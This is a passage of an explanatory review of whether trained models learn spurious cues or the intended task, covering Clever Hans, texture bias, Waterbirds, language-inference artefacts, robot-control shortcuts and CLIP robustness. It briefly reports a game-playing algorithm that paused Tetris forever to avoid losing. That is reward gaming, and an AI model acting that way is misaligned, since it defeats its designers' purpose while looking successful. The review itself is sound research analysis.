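# Do learned models respond to training cues or to the purpose of the task when conditions change?

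## What the question asks

Engineers train a machine-learning model by giving it many inputs together with the right answers, or by letting it act and scoring the outcome. An automatic procedure adjusts the model until its scores are good. A model can earn good scores by doing the task its designers had in mind, or by relying on some feature that happened to accompany the right answers in training. The two are hard to tell apart while conditions stay the same, but they lead to different behavior when conditions change. Researchers disagree about which one trained models mostly do.

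The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher. Von Osten claimed that Hans could add, read and keep a calendar, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested these claims and described the tests in *Clever Hans* (1911). Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans tapped the right total in 3 of 31 trials, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the sum. Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort cannot explain the gap.

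Hans was watching people's heads. After posing a problem, questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly, then jerked their heads up a tiny amount when he reached the right number of taps. Hans started tapping when they leaned forward and stopped when their heads jerked up. Pfungst then tested whether Hans was following this signal or doing the arithmetic. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) still uses the horse as a warning against crediting an animal, or an AI system, with an ability it lacks.

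The question asks what produces a trained model's correct answers, and what the model will do when a cue from training and the purpose of the task point to different answers.

Hans illustrates most of the terms. The head-jerk was a *cue*, a feature of the input or situation that goes with the right answer in training but doesn't make it right. The *task purpose* is what the designers wanted, which for Hans's trainer was arithmetic. An *intended rule* uses the features that make the answer right, here the two numbers, so it keeps working when the cues change. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that relies on a cue, so it works on the usual test data but fails when the cue stops being reliable. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, which is about large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026)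 use "shortcut" slightly differently, for the correlation between the cue and the right answer.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes cues that come from the world from cues that come from how the data was collected. Water in the background of a photograph is a cue from the world, since waterbirds do spend more time near water. A photographer's signature that appears on every waterbird photograph and no landbird photograph is a cue from data collection. A cue from the world may stay reliable for years, while the signature is likely to disappear when someone else takes the photographs.

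### How training picks a rule

In learning from labelled examples, the fitting procedure lowers one number, the average error over $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label and $\ell$ is the penalty for a poor answer. The procedure calculates how a slight change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect the average penalty, adjusts them all slightly to lower it, and repeats. For a model that takes actions, such as moves in a game, the procedure raises the average reward instead.

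Neither quantity includes the purpose of the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a model trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds gets images and labels, but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues imagine a network trained on pictures of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. The network could reduce its training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it would then mislabel a cow on a beach.

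Suppose there are two possible labels, and a cue agrees with the label in 95% of training cases. Rule C uses only the cue. Rule T uses the intended features, which are sometimes unclear, and is right 90% of the time however reliable the cue is. Rule C is therefore more accurate on the training data. An *in-distribution test* uses new examples from the same source as the training data, so the cue is just as reliable there. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which people test or use it. The second and third rows below are shifts.

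| Test data | Cue agrees with label | Rule C correct | Rule T correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Cue mostly reversed | 5% | 5% | 90% |

If the two rules err independently, then in 1,000 training cases both are right in 855 and both are wrong in 5. They disagree in the remaining 140, where C is right 95 times and T 45 times, so a learner that switches from T to C makes 50 fewer errors. Giving the learner both sets of features doesn't change this, because C is more likely to be right whenever the rules disagree. The best combined rule therefore gives the same answers as C, the shortcut, which is the correct choice by the measure that training uses.

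C's score is the rate at which the cue agrees with the label, so C scores higher than T in training only while that rate exceeds 90%. If designers replace slightly more than a ninth of the training set with balanced data, the overall rate drops below 90% and T scores higher. This is a simple example of how broad training might lead a model to follow the task's purpose, though it assumes a learner that compares the rules on error alone.

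Arjovsky and colleagues give a version with continuous variables. One variable causes the target, and another is an effect of the target with a little noise added. In their first training environment, least-squares regression puts a weight of 10/11 on the effect and 1/11 on the cause. In the second, where the cause and the target are noisier, the weights become 20/21 and 1/21. Regression on the cause alone keeps the same coefficient in both environments, and their proposed training method tries to exploit this stability.

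They also built a picture version with coloured handwritten digits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces it to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. The digit predicts the label 75% of the time. The colour predicts it 90% or 80% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time after the correlation flips. The rule that minimises average training error follows the colour, so after the flip it is wrong 90% of the time.

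If the cue agrees with the label in every training case, and T is also right in every case, both rules have zero error, and more data from the same source will never separate them. Something other than average error has to determine which rule the model learns, such as its architecture or how easily it picks up each feature. Researchers call it *underspecification* when several rules fit the training data and the usual test equally well.

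### Which changes tell the rules apart

A test can differ from training in how the inputs look or in what the cue implies about the label. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls the first *diversity shift* and the second *correlation shift*. Under diversity shift, some features occur only in training or only in the test, for example when a model trained on photographs has to classify cartoons. Under correlation shift, the features occur in both, but their relationship to the label changes. The labelling rule stays the same under both shifts, so an aeroplane is still labelled an aeroplane if its colour changes.

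Wiles and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, express a similar division in one line. For a label $y$ and some other attribute $a$,

$$p(y)=\sum_a p(y\mid a)\,p(a),$$

and a shift can alter how common each attribute value is, $p(a)$, or what that value implies about the label, $p(y\mid a)$.

Ye and colleagues also put a number on each shift, from 0 to 1. Their measure of correlation shift between training data $p$ and test data $q$ is

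$$D_{\rm cor}=\frac12\int\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz,$$

where $z$ ranges over the features that occur in both sets and do not determine the label. For the example above, if both cue values are equally common, the balanced test comes to 0.45 and the reversed test to 0.9. Diversity shift is zero in both.

Only a change in the link between cue and label separates C from T cleanly. If a test swaps photographs for sketches but leaves that link alone, C still scores 95%, while T may fall to 80% because wings are harder to make out in pencil. The model with the right rule then looks worse than the model with the wrong one. If the sketches also blur the cue, both scores fall, and the drop doesn't show which rule a model learned. If the test instead reverses the cue and keeps everything else the same, the two rules give different answers to the same input.

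A *conflict test* deliberately makes the cue point to one answer and the intended rule to another. Asking for 3 plus 4 and staying bent until the count reached 14 was a conflict test. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses such tests on robot-control models that act on camera images and a verbal instruction. In training, each task usually appears with a particular irrelevant visual cue. In-distribution trials keep those pairings, and shifted trials pair a task with another task's cue. In a shifted trial, a model that learned the intended rule does the task in the instruction, while a model that learned the shortcut attempts the task that belongs to the cue. The paper reports the rate of these cue-following attempts separately, which is useful because a robot can also fail without following the cue, for example by reaching for the right cup and dropping it.

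People cannot always see correlation shifts. Ye and colleagues estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-V2, a variant that looks practically identical.

Testing a model with a cue removed can also lead to a different conclusion from testing it with the cue present. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) reports experiments with artificial coloured squares as the cue. Models fully learned the robust features even from heavily biased training data, but relied on the squares when the test images contained them. So a model may have learned something like the intended rule and still not use it.

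### Nested sets of rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules into nested sets, using the example of a toy network that tells pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The widest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel. The next set contains only the rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these rely on quirks of those particular pictures and fail on new ones from the same source. The rest form a third set, the rules that also pass the in-distribution test.

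At least three quite different rules are still possible at that point. A network could use shape. It could count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Or it could use position, because in training the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. No in-distribution test, however large, can distinguish these rules. Pixel-counting fails when the sizes vary, and the position rule fails when the objects move. The innermost set contains the rules that still work after such shifts, including the shape rule.

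Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network that relied on position and guessed at random when position stopped being informative. They add that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

Whether a rule belongs in the innermost set depends on which shifts have been tested. The position rule would still work after a change of size, so passing one shifted test doesn't show that a rule is the intended one. The scheme also suits rules that are equally accurate on the training data better than it suits the 95-and-90 case, where a learner has to give up training accuracy to reach the intended rule, which minimizing average error does not encourage.

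### Whose purpose?

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". "Purpose" can mean the labelling rule (the process that assigned the labels or rewards), the designer's intention, or the user's need. A model can satisfy one of these but not another.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past human decisions and came to favour men. Removing applicants' names didn't fix the problem, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. The labels recorded whom people had chosen before, and gender helped to predict that. The designers, however, wanted the tool to find strong candidates. A manager with a vacancy has a narrower need, for someone who suits that particular job, and past decisions may never have recorded who did. The tool had therefore learned a feature that was useful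 for predicting its labels but was only a cue when judged by what the designers intended.

A model can also earn rewards without serving the purpose of the task. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris so that it never lost, instead of learning to play.

*Task purpose* means the designer's intention, and whether a feature is relevant or spurious can depend on that intention. Steinmann and colleagues observe that if someone wants to sort birds by habitat, the water in the background becomes relevant and the bird's own features become spurious. If the labels don't match the intention, a better learner or more of the same data will only reproduce the labels more closely.

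People who agree on these definitions can still disagree about what trained models do. One view is that models mostly learn cues, because cues are plentiful, often easy to learn, and useful for reducing average error. Another is that models learn the task if training is broad enough, since few cues stay reliable across enough different situations. A third is that training and the usual tests don't settle the question, because several rules fit equally well and only further evidence about a particular model can show which one it follows.

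## The case that models learn cues

On this view, a model that learns a shortcut is working as trained. The cue lowered its error and was often easier to learn than the feature the designers had in mind. In photos of cows, for example, grass is a large green area, while a cow's outline changes with every pose. A trained model will therefore probably rely on cues unless someone has taken steps to prevent it.

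Geirhos and colleagues write in their 2020 review that "DNNs [deep neural networks] always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem". They compare this tendency to the way speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". They doubt that more data will fix this, because large datasets still contain systematic biases.

The claim that networks learn the "easiest" features can't be false if "easiest" just means "whatever the network ended up learning". Geirhos and colleagues say that ease depends on the architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method together, and that researchers don't understand well how these interact. So the claim gets its content from experiments that show which features networks tend to learn over others, and from accounts of training that predict this in advance.

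### Texture against shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known of these experiments. The experiment tested whether four convolutional image classifiers trained on ImageNet recognise objects by building up shapes from edges, as many researchers had assumed.

They first tried silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. Drawings were also new to the networks, so this result was ambiguous in the same way as the sketch test described earlier. The researchers then made conflict images. They took 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, all of which the four networks classified correctly, and combined them using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface of another. This gave 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks and people classified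 the same images. People saw each one for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages cover only answers that matched one of the two cues. A substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks, and their answers to those images matched neither cue.

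This preference for texture seems to help models on ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's outline, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet test images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The small-patch network reached only 10.0% on this set. When an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images was tested on the conflict images, 81% of its answers that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape, up from 22%.

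The architecture was the same in both cases, so the network had been able to use shape all along, but training on ImageNet had done little to encourage it. This supports the cue view, but it also supports the rival view that suitable training produces the intended rule. Ignoring texture lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, where the network trained only on repainted images scored 82.6%. Training on both sets and then briefly on ImageNet alone eliminated this loss and raised the score to 93.3%.

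Texture is also an unusual cue because it is part of how an object looks. Wrinkled grey skin is part of an elephant's appearance, whereas the grass under a cow is only background. The result is good evidence that these networks preferred local features to global ones, but weaker evidence that they relied on something irrelevant.

### Hospitals, birds and sentences

Zech and colleagues (2018) studied a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that staff place on the patient before the scan. The token has nothing to do with pneumonia, but some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, so knowing the hospital helps a lot in predicting the diagnosis.

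Suppose half the scans come from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia and half from one where 2% do. A rule that uses only the token to score every scan from the first hospital as riskier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. At a third hospital, where all the scans carry the same token, the rule does no better than chance, and a test on scans from the first two hospitals can't reveal this.

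Average accuracy can also hide the problem, as the Waterbirds dataset of Sagawa and colleagues (2019) shows. It pairs landbirds and waterbirds with land and water backgrounds, giving four groups of images. In the version that Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) built for *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, the biased training set has 1,167 landbirds on land, 1,167 waterbirds on water, and only 62 of each on the other background. A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right but every image in the two small groups wrong. A model that was perfect on the large groups and at chance on the small ones would average 97.5%.

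Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on its worst group. It would be 0% for the first model and 50% for the second. Sagawa and colleagues also proposed a training method, Group DRO, that gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. Someone must first identify the cue and label the groups, which nobody had done for the metal tokens.

In language, the founding case is *natural language inference*. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Because the answer depends on how the sentences relate, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis cannot do the task, and if it beats chance, it must be using cues. Gururangan and colleagues (2018) found that certain words in a hypothesis went with certain labels. They traced these cues to the way people had written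 the examples and called them annotation artefacts.

A hypothesis-only classifier can show that a dataset contains a usable cue, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses HANS to test whether models rely on such cues. HANS is a set of examples in which rules of thumb about syntax conflict with the correct answer. Under one such rule, a hypothesis follows if all its words occur in the premise. By that rule, "The judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer thanked the judge", which is wrong. The paper concludes that models can get right answers by relying on such rules.

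Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case with BERT, a widely used language model of the time. On a test of argument comprehension, detecting the word "not" was enough to beat chance, and BERT's performance fell to chance once researchers removed the superficial cues from the dataset. BERT had relied on these cues even though it was trained on a great deal of general text before it was trained on arguments.

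### Why the easy feature wins

One proposed mechanism is *simplicity bias*, a tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give it an exact form. Let $|f|$ be the number of bits it takes to describe a rule $f$ in some fixed language, let $f^*$ be the intended rule, and let $X$ be the training inputs. An idealised learner picks the shortest rule that fits:

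$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\;|f|\quad\text{such that } f(x)=f^*(x)\text{ for every }x\in X.$$

Here, a shortcut is a rule that agrees with $f^*$ on all of $X$ but has a shorter description than $f^*$. Suppose the task is to accept strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training set contains every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings can be shorter than a procedure for counting and comparing, so the learner may pick the list and wrongly reject 000111.

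This preference is also what makes learning from limited data work. For a rule that fits $n$ random training examples, a standard result says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{error on new examples from the same source}\;\le\;\frac{|f|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, a 100-bit rule is wrong on at most about 0.7% of new cases, and a shorter rule has a tighter bound. A designer who removes the bias toward shorter rules loses this guarantee. But the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source, so a rule that relies on a shortcut can satisfy it too.

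Real networks don't measure description lengths. The usual training methods do seem to favour simple functions, though Geirhos and colleagues warn that strong claims about this hold only in simple cases. Simplicity also can't be the whole explanation. Steinmann and colleagues say that models sometimes learn the shortcut even when it isn't inherently easier, and that noise in the intended feature also favours the cue, as it did in the earlier comparison of rules C and T.

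A second mechanism, *gradient starvation*, concerns what happens after the model has picked up its first useful feature. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) made it the subject of a paper. A toy model with two features shows the steps. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The model computes a score

$$s=w_c x_c+w_t x_t$$

from a cue $x_c$ and an intended feature $x_t$, and answers with the sign of $s$. Both features always point the right way, but the cue is three times as strong: $x_c=3y$ and $x_t=y$. With the usual logistic loss, each training step changes the weights in proportion to

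$$\Delta w_c\propto 3(1-p),\qquad \Delta w_t\propto (1-p),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-ys}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the right answer.

Both updates contain the factor $1-p$, which measures how wrong the model still is. Starting from zero weights, $w_c$ grows three times as fast as $w_t$, so the cue supplies nine tenths of the score. As the weights grow, $p$ rises and both updates shrink. By the time the model is 99% confident, the update to $w_t$ has fallen to a fiftieth of its initial size, and $w_t$ has reached only 0.46. Without the cue, $w_t$ would need to reach 4.6 for the same confidence. The cue has removed most of the error, so the model has little left from which to learn anything else.

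If the cue is missing at test time, this toy model still answers correctly, but with 61% confidence. If the cue is reversed, it answers incorrectly with 97.5% confidence. The effect can be worse in a deep network, because the network must first build the intended feature from raw pixels or words, and the same shrinking factor scales the updates that would build it. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. Once a flash of light reliably predicts food, an animal sometimes fails to learn about a second signal that predicts it equally well.

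A large network can keep relying on a cue even when some training examples contradict it. In the biased bird dataset, the cue fails in 124 of 2,458 images. The model gets these wrong, so their $1-p$ stays large and they keep changing its weights. This ought to weaken its reliance on the cue, but as Steinmann and colleagues point out, a large network can also lower its error by memorising these images one by one and keep the background rule for everything else.

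### The pattern in 2026

The founding studies used models that are now old. Work from 2026 finds the same behaviour in newer kinds of system, with some exceptions.

In one simulated test in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, robot-control models learned two tasks with bowls in different places. Each task always had its own camera angle during training, and the shifted trials swapped the angles. The *shortcut rate* is the percentage of all swapped trials in which the robot attempts the task paired with the cue in training instead of the instructed one. In this test, that meant closing the gripper nearer to the wrong bowl's location. The figures below are averages over three training runs, all from the setting with the largest difference between the camera angles.

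| Model | Success, usual angle | Success, swapped angle | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

Three of these models ignored the instruction almost completely. SmolVLA, a much smaller model than π0 or π0.5, never went for the wrong bowl, but it completed the right task in only a tenth of the swapped trials, so the new angle disrupted its behaviour in some other way. All four had trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone didn't determine which rule a model learned. The models that relied on the cue could still follow instructions with different training. A change to the training procedure that made the image a less stable guide to the task cut π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success with swapped angles to 48%.

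The effect was smaller on a physical robot, at least with a weak cue. When only the colour of a cup was correlated with the task, SmolVLA's shortcut rate was 0%, and that of a variant with an older vision-language component was 17.5%. Adding a blue towel to the background of one task raised these rates to 27.5% and 100%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Yang and colleagues looked for the same thing in *chain-of-thought* models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with answers from 0 to 9. The models failed on problems much longer than those in training, but this failure doesn't identify the rule they had learned. So the researchers planted signals in the written steps. In one version, a number returned by an earlier step always equalled the final answer during training, so the model could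 copy it instead of calculating. The test problems had the same format, but that number no longer predicted the answer.

Across six planted signals, the chain-of-thought models scored 99.7% to 100% on the in-distribution test and 0.3% to 14.7% once the link between the signal and the correct answer was removed. Without that link, 69.7% to 99.3% of their answers matched the signal. In the copying version, 7.0% of answers were right and 92.7% were the copied number, so almost all the errors were copies.

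A second set of models worked on each sub-problem in a separate context that hid the signal, and they kept 86.0% to 99.7% accuracy after the change. The intended rule was therefore learnable from the same problems, and the extra text gave the first set something easier to learn. But these are six-layer networks trained from scratch on one synthetic task, and a large commercial model learns to reason very differently.

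Segmentation models, which label every pixel, show a subtler version of this. Achara and colleagues trained them to outline birds and identify which of two kinds they were, once with backgrounds unrelated to the kind of bird and once with backgrounds that matched it 95% of the time. They tested both versions on equal numbers of images from all four combinations of bird and background. With a standard network and loss, training on matched backgrounds raised the share of bird pixels labeled as the other kind from 5.7% to 12.6%. The share mistaken for background rose much less, from 2.6% to 4.0%, so the model still found the bird but misnamed it more often. Misnaming rose in all eight combinations of network and training method, including those with Group DRO.

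The results were less uniform with real photographs of cats and dogs, taken indoors or outdoors. Misnaming rose in six of eight combinations and fell in two.

The size of the bird effect also counts against the word "always" in the 2020 review. On a test with equal groups, a model that named birds purely by background would misname about half of the bird pixels it found. These models misnamed 12.6%, even though the background cue was 95% reliable, so they relied partly on the background but mostly on the bird.

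The evidence from fake-news detection is weaker. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained a multilingual language model on a collection of Urdu news in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. Its F1 score, which can range from 0 to 1, was 0.929 on held-out articles from the same collection. Haroon then tested it on 13,388 articles from another source, about half of them fake, with both kinds roughly 165 words long. The model classified 13,350 of them as fake.

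A rule of "long means fake" would do that. But when Haroon cut every article in the first collection to 50 words and retrained, the score on that collection fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the model could evidently do well there while relying much less on length. The two collections also differ in topic: one is heavy on geopolitics, the other on cricket and film. Testing the retrained model on the second collection would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report doing so. It also reports a transfer macro F1 of 0.005, which can't be right for a model with 50.1% accuracy on balanced data, since even calling everything fake would give about 0.33.

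A clearer example from the same paper is an English collection in which all the real articles came from Reuters and all the fake ones from particular flagged websites. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies scored a perfect 1.000 on it, more likely because they recognised the publishers' house styles than because word counts can detect lies that well. For sarcasm, a model trained on forum posts fell from 0.788 to 0.642 when tested on tweets, a moderate drop. The paper gives contradictory accounts of the opposite transfer, from tweets to forum posts, so that result is weak evidence.

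### Cues that researchers put there

The main objection to this evidence is that researchers built a strong cue into many of the datasets. Sagawa and colleagues put the birds on their backgrounds, and Yang and colleagues planted the signals. The robots learned only two tasks at a time, so the instruction only specified which of the two to do, and the image already showed that. A shortcut rate of 99% under those conditions shows that a model will follow a near-perfect cue when it gets one, but not how often ordinary training data contains one. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified their settings to make the failure easy to observe.

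The objection is right about those studies, but it does not apply to all the evidence. Nobody designed ImageNet to reward texture or placed metal tokens on patients to fool a classifier. The key words in the inference data and the short real articles in the Urdu collection were accidents of how people gathered the material. Even the constructed datasets may exaggerate less than they seem to. Before Achara and colleagues had selected any photographs to create a correlation, an automatic labelling rule classed 88% of the dog pictures in their pool as outdoor and 71% of the cat pictures as indoor.

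The accidental cases have a different weakness. They came to light because somebody noticed a model failing, or suspected that it would, and published the explanation. A classifier that works as well as before at a new hospital is less likely to become a famous example. Geirhos and colleagues call shortcut learning "ubiquitous", but they are generalising from a collection of failures, without counting the models that someone checked and found sound. Estimating an actual rate would require a sample of ordinary training sets, chosen before anyone knew whether they contained a cue, and a conflict test for each. Even that survey would miss the cues that nobody had thought of, because designing a conflict test requires knowing which cue to reverse.

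## The case that models learn the task

People who think models learn the task accept that models use shortcuts, but blame narrow training data. A cow classifier relies on grass because its training photographs come from pastures. If the designers add cows on beaches, in barns and in snow, a rule based on grass starts making errors, and training penalises them. Only the features that make an animal a cow work in all of these places.

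Suppose the training data come from ten equally large sources, and a cue agrees with the label 95% of the time in one source and 50% of the time in the other nine. The cue then agrees with the label only 54.5% of the time overall, so a rule that is right 90% of the time in every source is far more accurate. A model could still recognise each source and use a different cue for each, much as the X-ray network recognised hospitals. But it would have to learn ten cues and how to tell the sources apart, and each new source would add to what it has to learn, while the intended rule has to be learned only once. With enough variety, the intended rule becomes simpler than the set of cues, so the simplicity bias described earlier favours it.

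I think this is the best version of the argument because it needs no new assumption about how networks learn. It assumes that the intended rule fits the data about as well as the combination of cues, and that the sources differ in their cues, since mixing cannot remove a cue they all share.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models with higher accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as their training data are usually also more accurate on examples from a different source. They plotted the two accuracies against each other for more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. If models raised their scores mainly by finding cues peculiar to one dataset, a better score on that dataset wouldn't help much on other data.

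For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy})+b.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each pair. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For 162 models that classified satellite images, tested on later years and scored on their worst region, it accounted for 98.4%. Changing the amount of training data, the training time or the model's settings moved models along the line but not off it. Models usually lost accuracy on the new data, but those that were more accurate in-distribution were also more accurate after the shift.

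Accuracy gains on ImageNet carry over to ImageNet-V2, which is hard to explain if they come from quirks of a single dataset. But this doesn't show that the models learned the intended rule. ImageNet-V2 closely follows the original collection process, so most of ImageNet's cues probably work there too, even if slightly less well. A model that relied on those cues could fit the linear trend between accuracy on the two datasets as well as one that didn't.

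The pattern is much weaker in one case where hospital-specific cues could matter. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and tested them on samples from another, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

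Two later papers connect such breakdowns to cues more directly. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the accuracies form a moon shape instead of a line when the data contain a spurious correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) uses coloured digits whose colour is a less reliable cue in the test than in training. The line held when the training labels were clean, but broke down when models fitted noisy labels completely. Stopping training early restored it. The line therefore seems least dependable when the link between cue and label changes, which is the case that matters most here.

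### What broad data buys

A model can also do better than the line predicts. Researchers call the difference *effective robustness*. They fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts shifted accuracy from in-distribution accuracy for ordinary ImageNet models, then calculate

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

for a new model $f$. This avoids crediting a model with robustness merely because it is more accurate everywhere.

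The best-known example of high effective robustness is CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph with the name of each class and picks the closest match. It can therefore classify ImageNet photographs without any training on ImageNet, which researchers call *zero-shot* use. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose 6. If ordinary models that score 75% on ImageNet score 63% on ImageNet-V2, a CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNet-V2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

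In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford and colleagues (2021) broadly expected that a model would not be able to exploit cues that hold only in a dataset it had never trained on. It can still exploit cues that its training data share with the test. Across seven natural shifts, which use new photographs or drawings rather than digitally altered ones, zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

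Radford and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training set. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and also rose on ImageNet-V2. But it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings and other renditions, and by 3.8 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and on random backgrounds. The features hadn't changed, so the loss came from fitting the classifier to one dataset. This is consistent with narrow data causing shortcuts, although they say they don't know whether the extra ImageNet accuracy came from spurious correlations. Retraining the whole network on ImageNet also reduces robustness, though a significant amount remains, according to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023).

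Fang and colleagues tested which of CLIP's differences from earlier classifiers explains its robustness. They recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one model on the images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. The captions added no robustness. They also reduced the captions in a broader web collection to class labels, and a model trained on those labels was as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same images. Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of the data changes accuracy but not effective robustness, which rules out dataset size as the explanation. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's more diverse training images are the main cause.

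That looks like strong support for the broad-data view, but diverse images could help in two ways. They could teach a model a rule that works in unfamiliar conditions, or they could include the test conditions, so that the test no longer involves much of a shift.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that most resembled the test images and found that the retrained models lost little accuracy. This seemed to favour the view that models learn the task. But removing near-copies of particular test sketches leaves millions of other sketches in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at least 6.4% of the images in one such pruned collection, about 11 million, were still drawings, paintings or other renditions.

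Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore tried to remove all renditions. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, used some to train a classifier that separates photographs from renditions, and applied it to about 200 million images. This gave them 57 million images that were almost all photographs. They trained separate CLIP models from scratch on these images, on a random sample of the same size, and on a mixture in which renditions replaced 13 million of the photographs. They cleaned the test sets so that each contained only one kind of image.

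| Training images (57 million) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs plus 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data included none. Its accuracy on them relative to a model trained on a random sample was similar with anywhere from 4 million to 57 million training images, so adding photographs within that range didn't close the gap.

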